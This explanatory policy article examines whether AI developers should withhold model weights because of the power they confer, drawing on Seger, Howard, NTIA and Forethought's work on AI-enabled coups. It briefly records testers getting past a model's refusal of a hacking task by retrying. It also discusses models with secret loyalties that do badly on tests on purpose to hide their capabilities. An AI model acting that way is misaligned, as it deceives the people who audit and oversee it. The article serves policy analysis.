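# Withholding AI model weights because of the power they confer

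## What publishing weights means and what the proposal would change

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama series, whose weights anyone can download. Others release closed models, keeping the weights on servers they control. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface (API), if at all.

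Developers and governments usually decide whether to publish a model's weights by asking what criminals or terrorists could do with the model. Some authors and policies also worry that certain capabilities would help whoever holds them to seize a state, watch a whole population or dominate an economy. On this view, a developer should also withhold the weights of a model with these power-conferring capabilities, even if terrorists would have no use for it. The main objection is that the developer and any governments it works with would still have the model, and they may be the people there was most reason to fear.

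### Why publication cannot be undone

People often call open-weight models open source, usually incorrectly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. But the weights are what matter for who holds power.

A developer cannot take back published weights, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot force a repair onto those copies either. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests,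 though sometimes they don't need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

Withholding weights can also harm researchers and companies that can't afford to train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They depend on weights published by others, for instance to adapt a model to a minority language or to keep medical records on their own machines.

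A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has published, which is a good general reason for caution. This reason is weaker where power is at stake, because someone with exclusive access to AI much stronger than everyone else's might use the delay to entrench themselves, and that could be just as hard to reverse.

### From internal use to download

Several arrangements lie between keeping a model secret and posting it online. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. Four are enough here, including selected access, which is not on their list.

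| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Selected access | Outside organisations that the developer picks | Watch the use, change the terms, end the arrangement | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026 |
| Public access, paid or free | Users of an app or API, some of whom may also train the model further on the developer's servers | Filter requests, ban users, repair or retire the model | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
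| Download | Anyone with enough hardware | Offer a newer version | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

Every row above the last counts as withholding, so the term covers both a company that sells access to its model to millions of customers and one that tells nobody its model exists. Selling access lets more people use a capability, but the seller keeps control over it because it can raise the price or close a customer's account.

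A model can also move down the table. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Two months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking skill.

Even being able to download a model's weights doesn't give everyone full access in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's release from people's ability to use it, and gives prices for the hardware needed. Running a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. The hardware for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000. Renting is cheaper, and small distilled models run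 on a laptop, but an individual who downloads the largest weights may not be able to run them.

### A misuse threshold at work

A misuse threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one for the release of weights, calling it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

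The proposal's main example is a model with the skill of an expert virologist. A developer that suspects its new model is that good would test it before release and have independent evaluators assess the risk. One suggested test is whether amateurs, working in a sealed-off setting, can make a powerful biological or cyber weapon with the model's help. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer weighs the costs and benefits of publishing. If it crosses the threshold, the weights stay private, but the developer may still offer public access through an API, where it can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, and unlock the dangerous knowledge for virologists who prove their identity and explain why they need it. States would ideally also agree to ban the publication of expert-level virologist models, much as they agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention.

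The rule rests on the view that great powers can deter one another, whereas terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so it is necessary to limit what they can do. Downloadable weights make that difficult. A terrorist group could train the model further on virology papers and remove its safeguards unobserved, and later improvements might make it more capable than it was when the developer tested it. The proposal treats nonproliferation as a temporary measure that allows time to stockpile protective equipment and harden infrastructure.

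In all of this the developer is the guard, and the danger comes from outside.

### Capabilities that confer power

When a capability confers power, the people guarding the weights may be the ones who misuse it. Three such capabilities matter here. Help with a coup is anything that makes it easier for a small group to take over a state, such as AI that does the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders (the research group Forethought published a report on this in 2025). Mass surveillance means following a whole population closely enough to find and stop opposition. Decisive economic dominance is an economic lead so large that rivals and governments can no longer check its holder.

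A government or the developer itself is most likely to abuse any of these, because an ordinary criminal has no population to watch or army to replace. A rule against publishing weights would not restrain the developer, which already has them.

The harm also depends on who else has the capability. A recipe for a pathogen is much more dangerous when everybody has it, whereas an AI that gives one company an unbeatable lead gives it a much smaller one if its competitors run the same AI. Sharing the model does less to reduce the harm from surveillance, because a citizen who downloads the state's surveillance model does not become harder to watch.

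Evaluators of open models often ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate over successive releases. For power-conferring capabilities, the measure must also allow negative values, because a release may reduce risk by taking an advantage away from someone.

Hardly anyone proposes withholding weights solely because of the power they confer. Most texts list surveillance as one misuse among several, or restrict one capability for several reasons at once, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues name fully autonomous AI research as one of three critical capabilities, along with virology and cyberattack. They fear that a state with a "strategic monopoly" could use AI surveillance to build an unshakable totalitarian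 regime, and that the owners of computing power could capture most of the gains from automation. Yet they would restrict a model's weights because it can create weapons of mass destruction or has advanced skill in virology or cyberattack, not because it enables surveillance or economic dominance. They rely on rival states' threats to sabotage a runaway project to prevent a monopoly, and they suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power to counter concentrated wealth. They would have responsible states share weaponizable weights, a position between open release and a single holder.

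### The self-defeat objection

A state partner is a government body that has access to a withheld model or influence over who else gets access.

1. Withholding removes the capability from the public.
2. The developer and its state partners keep it.
3. The harm comes from unequal possession.
4. So withholding increases the harm.

The argument compares withholding weights with publishing them. It does not apply to a developer that never builds the model or that deletes it, because premise 2 is then false.

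The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that publication would have made possession more equal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on the number of AI chips as well as on the quality of the AI. A student and a company with a hundred thousand chips can both download published weights, but only the company can run enough copies to serve as a workforce. An attacker needs far less computing power. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. So a release could give a criminal all he needs while giving citizens little protection against a state. Still, universities, mid-sized firms and smaller governments can afford a few hundred thousand dollars of hardware, and they might help check a would-be monopolist.

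The events and proposals of 2023 to 2026 test different parts of the argument. Premise 1 depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model, a question covered by formal work on whom withholding delays. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give Claude Mythos to selected partners tests premise 2 because it shows who gets access to a withheld model. Automated AI research also tests premise 2, since a developer may gain most from a model that it uses only internally. Schemes between withholding and publishing are meant to make premise 2 false by giving more people access without letting them download the weights. Premise 3 was at issue in the first debates of 2023 and 2024, and it is at issue again in discussions of coups and mass surveillance. The open-weights letter of July 2026 raises the question of whether release spreads power at all, which the argument assumes without stating.

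### How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

Premise 1 can be tested partly by measuring how long open developers take to match a closed model. If they match it within months, withholding its weights only delays public access to similar capabilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months. Mozilla repeated that figure in September alongside its own estimate of 4.4 months.

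Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models for each day from January 1 to May 28. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found a lag of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

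The newest estimate of how long open models lag behind the frontier is shorter still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, it found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

The measured lag is longer on tests that developers cannot prepare for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included non-public benchmarks when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of a model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8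 to 10 months on private ones. Three or four months is therefore probably the low end.

In hacking, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and Barry found a gap of 6 to 7 months in October. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. They may need that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's studies, includes an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Someone worried about concentrated power would see the same months as a head start for the developer.

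That head start may be longer than any of these figures, because they all compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

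## The first arguments, 2023 and 2024: Seger, Howard and the US Commerce Department

In mid-2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model, and the best open-weight models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones. People on both sides of the debate were mostly arguing about models that did not exist yet. Some of their forecasts now look wrong, but the disagreement about power is unresolved.

### The case for keeping some models closed

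Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the case for withholding weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected models that would soon match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks, and argued that the risks of publishing some of these would outweigh the benefits, at least until society had better defences. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish.

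Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because programmers can usually fix a bug completely once somebody finds it, and automatic updates carry the fix to everyone. Seger and colleagues doubted that the same would be true of AI, because nobody understands the models well enough to repair them reliably. People with a downloaded copy may also have a reason to refuse a safety update, since it often removes something the old version could do.

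They took this reasoning from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who also ask whether an attacker would have obtained the technology anyway. If so, publishing it does less harm. This question matters a great deal for surveillance.

The paper lists five kinds of malicious use: influence operations, surveillance and population control, scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Its example of an influence operation is CounterCloud, an experimental system that found political articles, wrote rebuttals and promoted them through fake journalists' profiles. The concern about surveillance is that AI makes it cheap to analyse everything a state collects, from faces and voices to police records. The paper describes authoritarian governments as the most likely users of such tools, but notes that other governments use them too.

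Seger and colleagues recommend withholding models that, for example, help make biological or chemical weapons, enable attacks on critical infrastructure, or are highly effective at manipulation. The last example in effect still covers influence operations, but surveillance is no longer included. Leaving it out makes sense by Shevlane and Dafoe's question, because a government that wants to watch its population can often build or buy what it needs, so withholding the weights would hardly slow it down. The exception is a poor government with few engineers, which might gain a lot from a free download.

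Seger's paper also discusses whether publication spreads power. It separates four things people mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it or govern it. Publication helps most with development and least with governance, since a programmer who downloads a model gets no say in what its developer builds next. Even in development the help is limited. Training a leading model then cost $10 million to $100 million in computing, and forecasts ran to $1 billion or more, so outsiders could adapt a published model but would struggle to build its successor. The original developer could also add their improvements to its own products and hire people who already knew its tools.

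This is an early reply to the self-defeat objection, because it challenges the assumption that publication makes possession more equal. But it shows only that publication would not close the gap. Publication might still narrow it, and a narrower gap could be worth having for someone worried about a coup or a monopoly.

Seger and colleagues accept that AI companies will gain political and economic power as their models improve. Some of their alternatives to publication would let outsiders examine a model without giving it to everyone:

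- In a staged release, the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and watches how people misuse each one.
- Approved researchers get a special API that allows deeper study, or download the weights after an identity check.
- Members of the public earn rewards for reporting safety failures. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, though few told it anything new.

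A developer could favour friendly researchers, so the paper suggests that an independent body decide who gets access. Even then, a researcher with access can report a problem but cannot stop the developer from using its own model.

Other proposals answer the objection better than research access does, because they would leave the model with the developer but limit what the developer could do with it. Citizens' assemblies could advise on major decisions, and boards chosen partly by lot could oversee companies. A trust run by a representative sample of the public could hold a "golden share" that outvotes all the others. Developers could promise in advance to give away extraordinary profits, and democratic governments could regulate. However, somebody has to adopt these measures, and a company about to gain decisive economic dominance has little reason to do so voluntarily.

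By 2026 the cyberattack risk was no longer hypothetical. The paper had predicted that open development would struggle at the frontier, but by then it was only months behind.

### Howard's argument that restriction defeats itself

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* is an early full statement of the self-defeat objection. It came out in July 2023, shortly before the paper by Seger and colleagues. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a licence to deploy or even train them. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped him sharpen the critique.

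1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen: nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to rule out misuse is to stop people from using the model directly and offer them a narrow service such as ChatGPT instead.
2. People with the full model can do far more than customers of the service. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next model, so their lead grows.
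3. Licensing makes the lead permanent, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good. The licensing board becomes one of the most powerful bodies in the world.
4. Everyone who wants money or power now needs the full model. Rich companies and governments train their own, others steal or bribe, and ambitious people work their way into the organisations that have it.
5. The models therefore end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone else lacks the means to defend themselves.
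6. Power differences this large lead to subjugation or violence. With AI surveillance on the side of the powerful, even violence might not undo them.

Howard says this applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be a pity but tolerable. He would rather regulate how people use AI, by holding them liable for harm, making them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment such as DNA printers. He also thinks there is time to get this right, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%.

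Howard's argument considers only access to the full model or to a narrow service, but there are arrangements in between. A developer can let customers retrain a model on its servers, or give researchers the deeper access that Seger and colleagues describe. Howard partly anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he notes that OpenAI planned to offer some retraining of GPT-4 but would have had more than a year's head start by then. Late access that the developer can withdraw is better than none, but it still leaves users at a disadvantage to the developer.

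Howard is probably right that the full model helps its owner build a better one, but it is less clear that publication would fix this. He points out that Google has more data than anyone else, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Google would keep all of these even if it published every model it had, so part of its lead would remain.

Howard put the price of training a model like GPT-4 at around $100 million, which he thought hundreds of companies could afford. If so, a developer that keeps its weights private does not have exclusive access to a model that capable for long, because others can train something similar unless a licensing system forbids it. His argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against a company that declines to publish its weights, and people who quote it against withholding tend to miss the difference.

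Howard also believes that restricted weights will leak. For example, in early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week they were all over the internet. But Meta had sent those weights to people's own machines, and a developer can guard weights better if they never leave its servers. And if weights leak as easily as Howard thinks, the few who hold them cannot keep their monopoly. He could answer that thieves and spies get the leaked copies first, while law-abiding people wait or go without, which seems plausible, at least for a while.

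Howard's point about enforcement is more worrying. Gamers' computers contain the same kind of chips that train AI, and he thought volunteers could pool them. To stop that, a government would have to monitor private computers, so a rule meant to prevent abuse of power would require mass surveillance. But the open-weight models that have kept near the frontier came from companies with data centres, which a government can monitor without searching people's homes.

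Howard argues that giving everybody the best AI would help defence, because most people are not criminals and defenders would far outnumber attackers. This argument is weak for pathogens, since one attacker may be enough and a vaccine takes time. It is more convincing for concentrated power, where the attacker is a large organisation and the defenders include courts, journalists, rival companies and smaller states, all of which could use the same model.

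Howard's remaining claim is that great inequality of power ends in violence. He supports it with a general appeal to history rather than specific cases. States have long had weapons that their citizens lack, and in many countries elections and courts have made this tolerable. The best reply to him is therefore to govern whoever holds the model, through bodies like the boards and trusts described above. Howard answers that the companies would know far more about their models than any regulator would, and might become more powerful than any state. The disagreement is over whether institutions can control an organisation whose AI is much better than their own, and in 2023 nobody had evidence either way.

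A milder version appeared in 2024 in an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute. It calls the concentration of power "a fundamental AI risk" and warns that licensing could leave AI development to the largest companies. The harm it describes is an ordinary oligopoly, with schools and small businesses having to accept whatever one corporation offers, so the argument works even if AI never becomes powerful enough to topple a state. The essay also mentions that the French company Mistral, which started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024. The public's access to strong open models depends on a few companies continuing to find it worthwhile to publish them.

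After three years of rapid progress, the 2043 estimate looks far too low. Open models have also stayed closer to the frontier than Howard feared. In 2026 he proposed a new arrangement, partway between keeping a model private and publishing it.

### The marginal-risk test

Much of the early argument about misuse made little progress because people compared different things. One researcher would show that an open model could explain how a dangerous virus works, and another would reply that Wikipedia could too. To address this, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step test of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The table shows their questions and their shortened answers for sexual images of real people made without consent. The last column applies the same questions to a case they did not consider, a developer with exclusive access to a very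 strong model.

| Step | Question | Sexual images without consent | A developer's exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and celebrities | The developer or a state partner entrenches itself |
| Existing risk | How bad is it without open models? | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already cause harm | Possibly severe, as the developer needs no download |
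| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Platforms take down some images | Laws, elections, competitors |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | A lot: they make it easy to depict a specific person | Possibly less than nothing, if others catch up |
| New defences | How easily can society adapt? | With difficulty, as the models run on a laptop or phone | Others may use the model to check the developer |
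| Assumptions | What is uncertain? | Whether new laws can reach anonymous channels | Whether others have enough chips |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the test and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, though they stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. In their own analysis, open models added considerable risk of nonconsensual intimate images but little risk from automated searches for software flaws, for which attackers and defenders had long had tools.

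As the last column suggests, the test can be stretched to cover a harm that depends on relative advantage. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations, such as release through an API, and the result can be negative. But they designed the test to find harm done by people who get a model because of its release. They discuss the spread of power separately, as a benefit, in the fairly modest sense that more people decide how a model should behave and markets are less concentrated. They also say that the test cannot weigh benefits against risks and ignores the downsides of withholding a model. Those limits may be acceptable when the danger is a pathogen, but when it is an exclusive lead, the downsides of withholding are most of what needs to be assessed.

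The analyst also has to know what the developer is keeping back. Suppose a company's best public model scores 10 on some scale of capability and everyone else's best scores 6. If the company publishes that model's weights, the gap appears to fall from 4 to 0. But if it also has an unannounced model that scores 13, the gap really falls from 7 to 3, and the company is still well ahead. Someone who compares only the models on the market would wrongly conclude that the release had closed the gap.

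A single figure for marginal risk can also hide that one release changes several relationships at once. Publication may help citizens catch up in power with a powerful company, which reduces one danger, but also help a hostile state catch up with its neighbours, which increases another. It would make more sense to run the test separately for each pair, comparing who could dominate whom before and after the release.

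The low estimate for hacking is now out of date, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show.

### The Commerce Department chooses to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

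NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk but made it stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed models, smaller AI models or other technologies, and if it came from future releases rather than weights already in circulation. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It could therefore consider a company's abuse of its own closed model only indirectly, as something openness might help prevent.

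NTIA's summary lists decentralised market control as a benefit of open weights with little qualification, but the chapter on competition is more doubtful. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, while the proposed national research facility for academics would have received $2.6 billion over six years. Meta was on course to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while leading universities had hundreds. Given such differences, NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much among the companies that build the leading models, but would help smaller companies compete in the products built on top. It also warned that a large number of such products could make the industry look more competitive than it was.

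The argument on the other side was that rival states could take American weights and spend the money they saved on other things, including military uses such as target recognition and drone swarms. Their use of the weights would weaken the export controls meant to deny them advanced chips, and the American developer would never know about it. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model was closed. NTIA also concluded from this that rivals may use closed models even when open ones are available. It saw a strategic benefit in openness too, since allies and developing countries might build on American models instead of a rival's.

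NTIA did not say which consideration mattered more. It thought that nobody knew how much open weights helped rival militaries, and that the evidence overall neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. Restricting weights would stop some of the research that could settle the question, might violate the constitutional protection of free speech, and would achieve little if other countries published similar models. Leaving the matter to the market, or actively promoting openness, would make it harder for the government to detect emerging risks. NTIA therefore recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict weights if the added risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

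An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons. If a model could help someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon, using materials from a supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the weights or the materials.

NTIA acknowledged that, with monitoring, proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release. So it wanted the government to test leading closed models as an early warning, and to measure the "policymaking runway", the time that open models take to match them. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

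The plan also treats power unevenly. NTIA described thresholds for restricting weights, but none at which a closed developer's lead would be so dangerous that someone should publish. None of its headings covers what a government might do to its own citizens with a closed model. Yet officials would learn from the early-warning tests what the strongest models can do before the public has anything similar, which brings the government partway to being a state partner. NTIA did consider relative advantage, but mainly between countries and between companies.

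Since then, the time gained by withholding weights has shrunk to months, and Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models. Restricting American weights would therefore do much less now to keep strong models from rival states. Whether releasing weights decentralises control was again in dispute in July 2026, when the industry published its open-weights letter.

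## Capabilities that help a coup: the Forethought report of 2025

NTIA had no plan for the case in which a closed developer's lead is the danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar addressed that case nine months later in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about the heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials, who are largely the same people who still have a model when its developer withholds it from everyone else.

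Forethought only partly supports withholding capabilities that confer power. It would keep military capabilities from the public, but it wants developers to share others as widely as possible, and it considers a capability most dangerous when only one actor has it. Forethought says it advises staff at frontier AI companies on these risks.

### What a coup needs

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, most of whom never agreed to it. Davidson, drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh, explained how this works in an August 2025 podcast, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so the plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A small force may be enough. Forethought cites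 the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

An executive coup is slower. An elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. He too depends on officials and supporters who go along with each step.

In mature democracies, soldiers and officials usually refuse to help a coup. AI could make their refusal matter less, because a leader who can replace them with robots and AI systems has fewer people to persuade. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he thinks industrialisation helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated and free population. AI could remove that advantage, he said.

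Forethought concentrates on AI that outperforms the best human experts at whatever matters for taking power. It names four coup-enabling capabilities in particular:

- Weapons design. One company's AI could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Automated factories could then build the weapons without workers who might talk.
- Strategic planning, such as choosing allies or finding a gap in a constitution.
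- Persuasion, for winning elections, spreading propaganda and justifying each step.
- Cyber offence, which might let someone take over the robots that an army already has.

The number of AI systems matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, all working around the clock, if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain. Forethought treats skill at AI research as a further danger because it could bring the other four capabilities at about the same time.

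No army had such systems in April 2025, and the whole argument is about AI much more capable than any that existed then. The argument does not depend on anyone having solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. A plotter who wrongly believes his AI is obedient could still carry out the coup and then lose control to the AI.

### Loyalty, open and secret

The report has three risk factors, and publishing weights would affect each of them differently.

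Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey one leader without question, which human staff rarely do. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. Their makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled what they should do when the two conflict. Publishing model weights would hardly help because, as Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast, citizens with an equally good AI still couldn't install it on the army's robots. The remedies are rules about what the robots may do and whose orders they follow.

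A secret loyalty is harder to see because the AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. The executive might order the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after, until a later model with the same loyalty runs military equipment.

Published weights might help to expose a hidden loyalty in a model. Davidson thinks a company that built one in would want to lock the weights away afterwards, because somebody could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy. The company couldn't do that once thousands of people had downloaded the model. It could, however, publish a model without the loyalty and sell the army a different one. Auditors may also need the training data and code to find a well-hidden loyalty, and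 developers of open-weight models rarely publish enough about either.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that one person or a small group has much stronger AI capabilities than everyone else. Withholding model weights bears most directly on this factor. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country.

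Forethought describes two ways a plotter with exclusive access could stage a coup without loyal robots: hacking the army's existing robots or secretly building a new force. Davidson was more cautious on the podcast. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a head of state could stage a coup this way, he replied that it was "a lot less clear" than with openly loyal robots. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to put loyal systems into the army. Without such systems, the plotter would need something like a hidden factory producing extraordinary weapons, which assumes that superintelligent AI would be extremely capable.

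That matters for the self-defeat objection. Withholding a model may provide only one of the things a coup needs, and a president who openly demands an obedient robot army doesn't need a better strategist than his opponents have.

### How safety restrictions narrow access

Forethought expects that fewer companies will be at the frontier and that fewer people inside each company will be able to use its best models.

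Fewer companies may develop AI models as training grows more expensive. AI also resembles a natural monopoly, because serving one more customer costs little once a model exists. The first company to automate its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects, partly to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. The leader can try to stay ahead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

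A footnote to the report gives reasons to expect the opposite. More than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a developer could come close to the frontier with fairly little computing power. Thieves might also steal weights. The report also notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling threefold each year, so poorer developers could often match a frontier model one or two years later. The footnotes have so far proved more accurate than the main text, since open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. But access within a company can still narrow as the number of companies grows.

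A company that has built a model with dangerous skill at hacking or weapons research will probably not release it, for good safety reasons. Safety testing will also delay the release of less dangerous models. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, while OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it when Forethought's report came out. The more seriously a company takes safety, the longer such delays may become.

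In early 2025 many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards and rarely refuse a request. Forethought expects companies to limit this access too as the models become more dangerous, but the limits may not apply to leaders. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on the ground that it saves time or reduces the company's legal liability, and a head of state or general could cite national security. Ordinary employees would find it hard to stop either of them. Senior people could also assign more computing power to their own projects.

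Automating research removes another check. Companies let many researchers use their best models because the researchers need them for their work. Once AI does the research, a company has less reason to give anyone but its leaders access. In this account, the restrictions can begin without anyone planning a coup.

Outsiders might not be able to see the result. In April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a leader with secretly loyal AI could tell it to do badly on tests.

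Forethought describes a mechanism for premise 2 of the self-defeat objection and makes the premise more specific. The capability stays with the developer, but only two or three people there may end up controlling it. Davidson later added that companies have exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state has to intervene in a company's work to get it. He thought the company faced a harder task once it had access, because it would have to hide the loyalties of the systems it sold, while a president could demand loyalty openly.

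### Who should get which capability

Forethought recommends a different degree of sharing for each dangerous capability, as shown in the table below. The last column adds what each recommendation would mean for a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

| Capability | Who should have it | Main concern | Consequence for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Not the public; several government bodies oversee its development and use | A company or a few officials could build a force unobserved | Withhold |
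| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, later many more | A defender could exploit a flaw instead of repairing it | Withhold until they have made the most important repairs |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, auditors and government safety institutes | A leader could create loyalties that nobody else can detect | Withhold, but give auditors full use |
| Strategy | The public, in most cases | One actor could outmanoeuvre everyone else | Publish, or offer access to all |

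For cyber capabilities, Forethought recommends that AI companies and the military repair their own systems first, because an attacker who got into either could do the most damage. It would exclude company executives and staff who work on the last stage of a model's training from the repairs, since they are well placed to insert secret loyalties. It would also have several people watch the process, so that nobody is the only one to know about a serious flaw.

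Forethought says no team or group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether because they have a better model or more chips to run it on.

Forethought is most willing to share strategic capabilities. It thinks that sharing them widely would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that most of them would benefit the public. People could even use them to forecast a coup and work out how to prevent it. The main exception would be persuasion so powerful that it destabilises society when everyone has it. If a company can't make a strategic capability public, Forethought recommends sharing it with board members, many employees, auditors, legislators from different parties, foreign officials, journalists and academics. They should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives or, failing that, at least be able to read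 records of how others use it.

The schedule is hard to apply to published weights because a leading model may well have all four capabilities, and its weights come as a single package. Through an API, a developer can give strategic advice to everybody, limit hacking help to vetted defenders, and refuse to design weapons. Published weights don't allow these distinctions, so a decision to publish has to follow the schedule's strictest row. For a model that is very good at everything, Forethought's schedule would probably mean a closed model with many users, some of them with special privileges.

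Broad access through an API is very different from exclusive access, but the developer can end it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it expects that one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight. The developer could shut off an API that serves journalists and opposition parties in the week they need it, whereas nobody can switch off a model they have downloaded. That publication cannot be undone is therefore one of the best arguments for publishing weights as a protection against coups, although it is a serious drawback where pathogens are concerned.

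### No one, one actor, several or everyone

Forethought compares four possibilities: no one has a dangerous capability, one actor has it, several trusted actors have it, or everyone does. It considers two dangers, a coup and the proliferation of the capability to terrorists or foreign adversaries.

The risk of proliferation is highest when everyone has access to a capability, and it falls as fewer people do. But the risk of a coup is low when everyone has the capability, rises as the group shrinks, and is highest when a single actor has it. If that actor loses access too, the risk falls again. A company that thinks only about terrorists will therefore keep reducing the number of users, and each reduction will seem like progress. It will probably stop when it is the only user left, because it wants to keep using the model.

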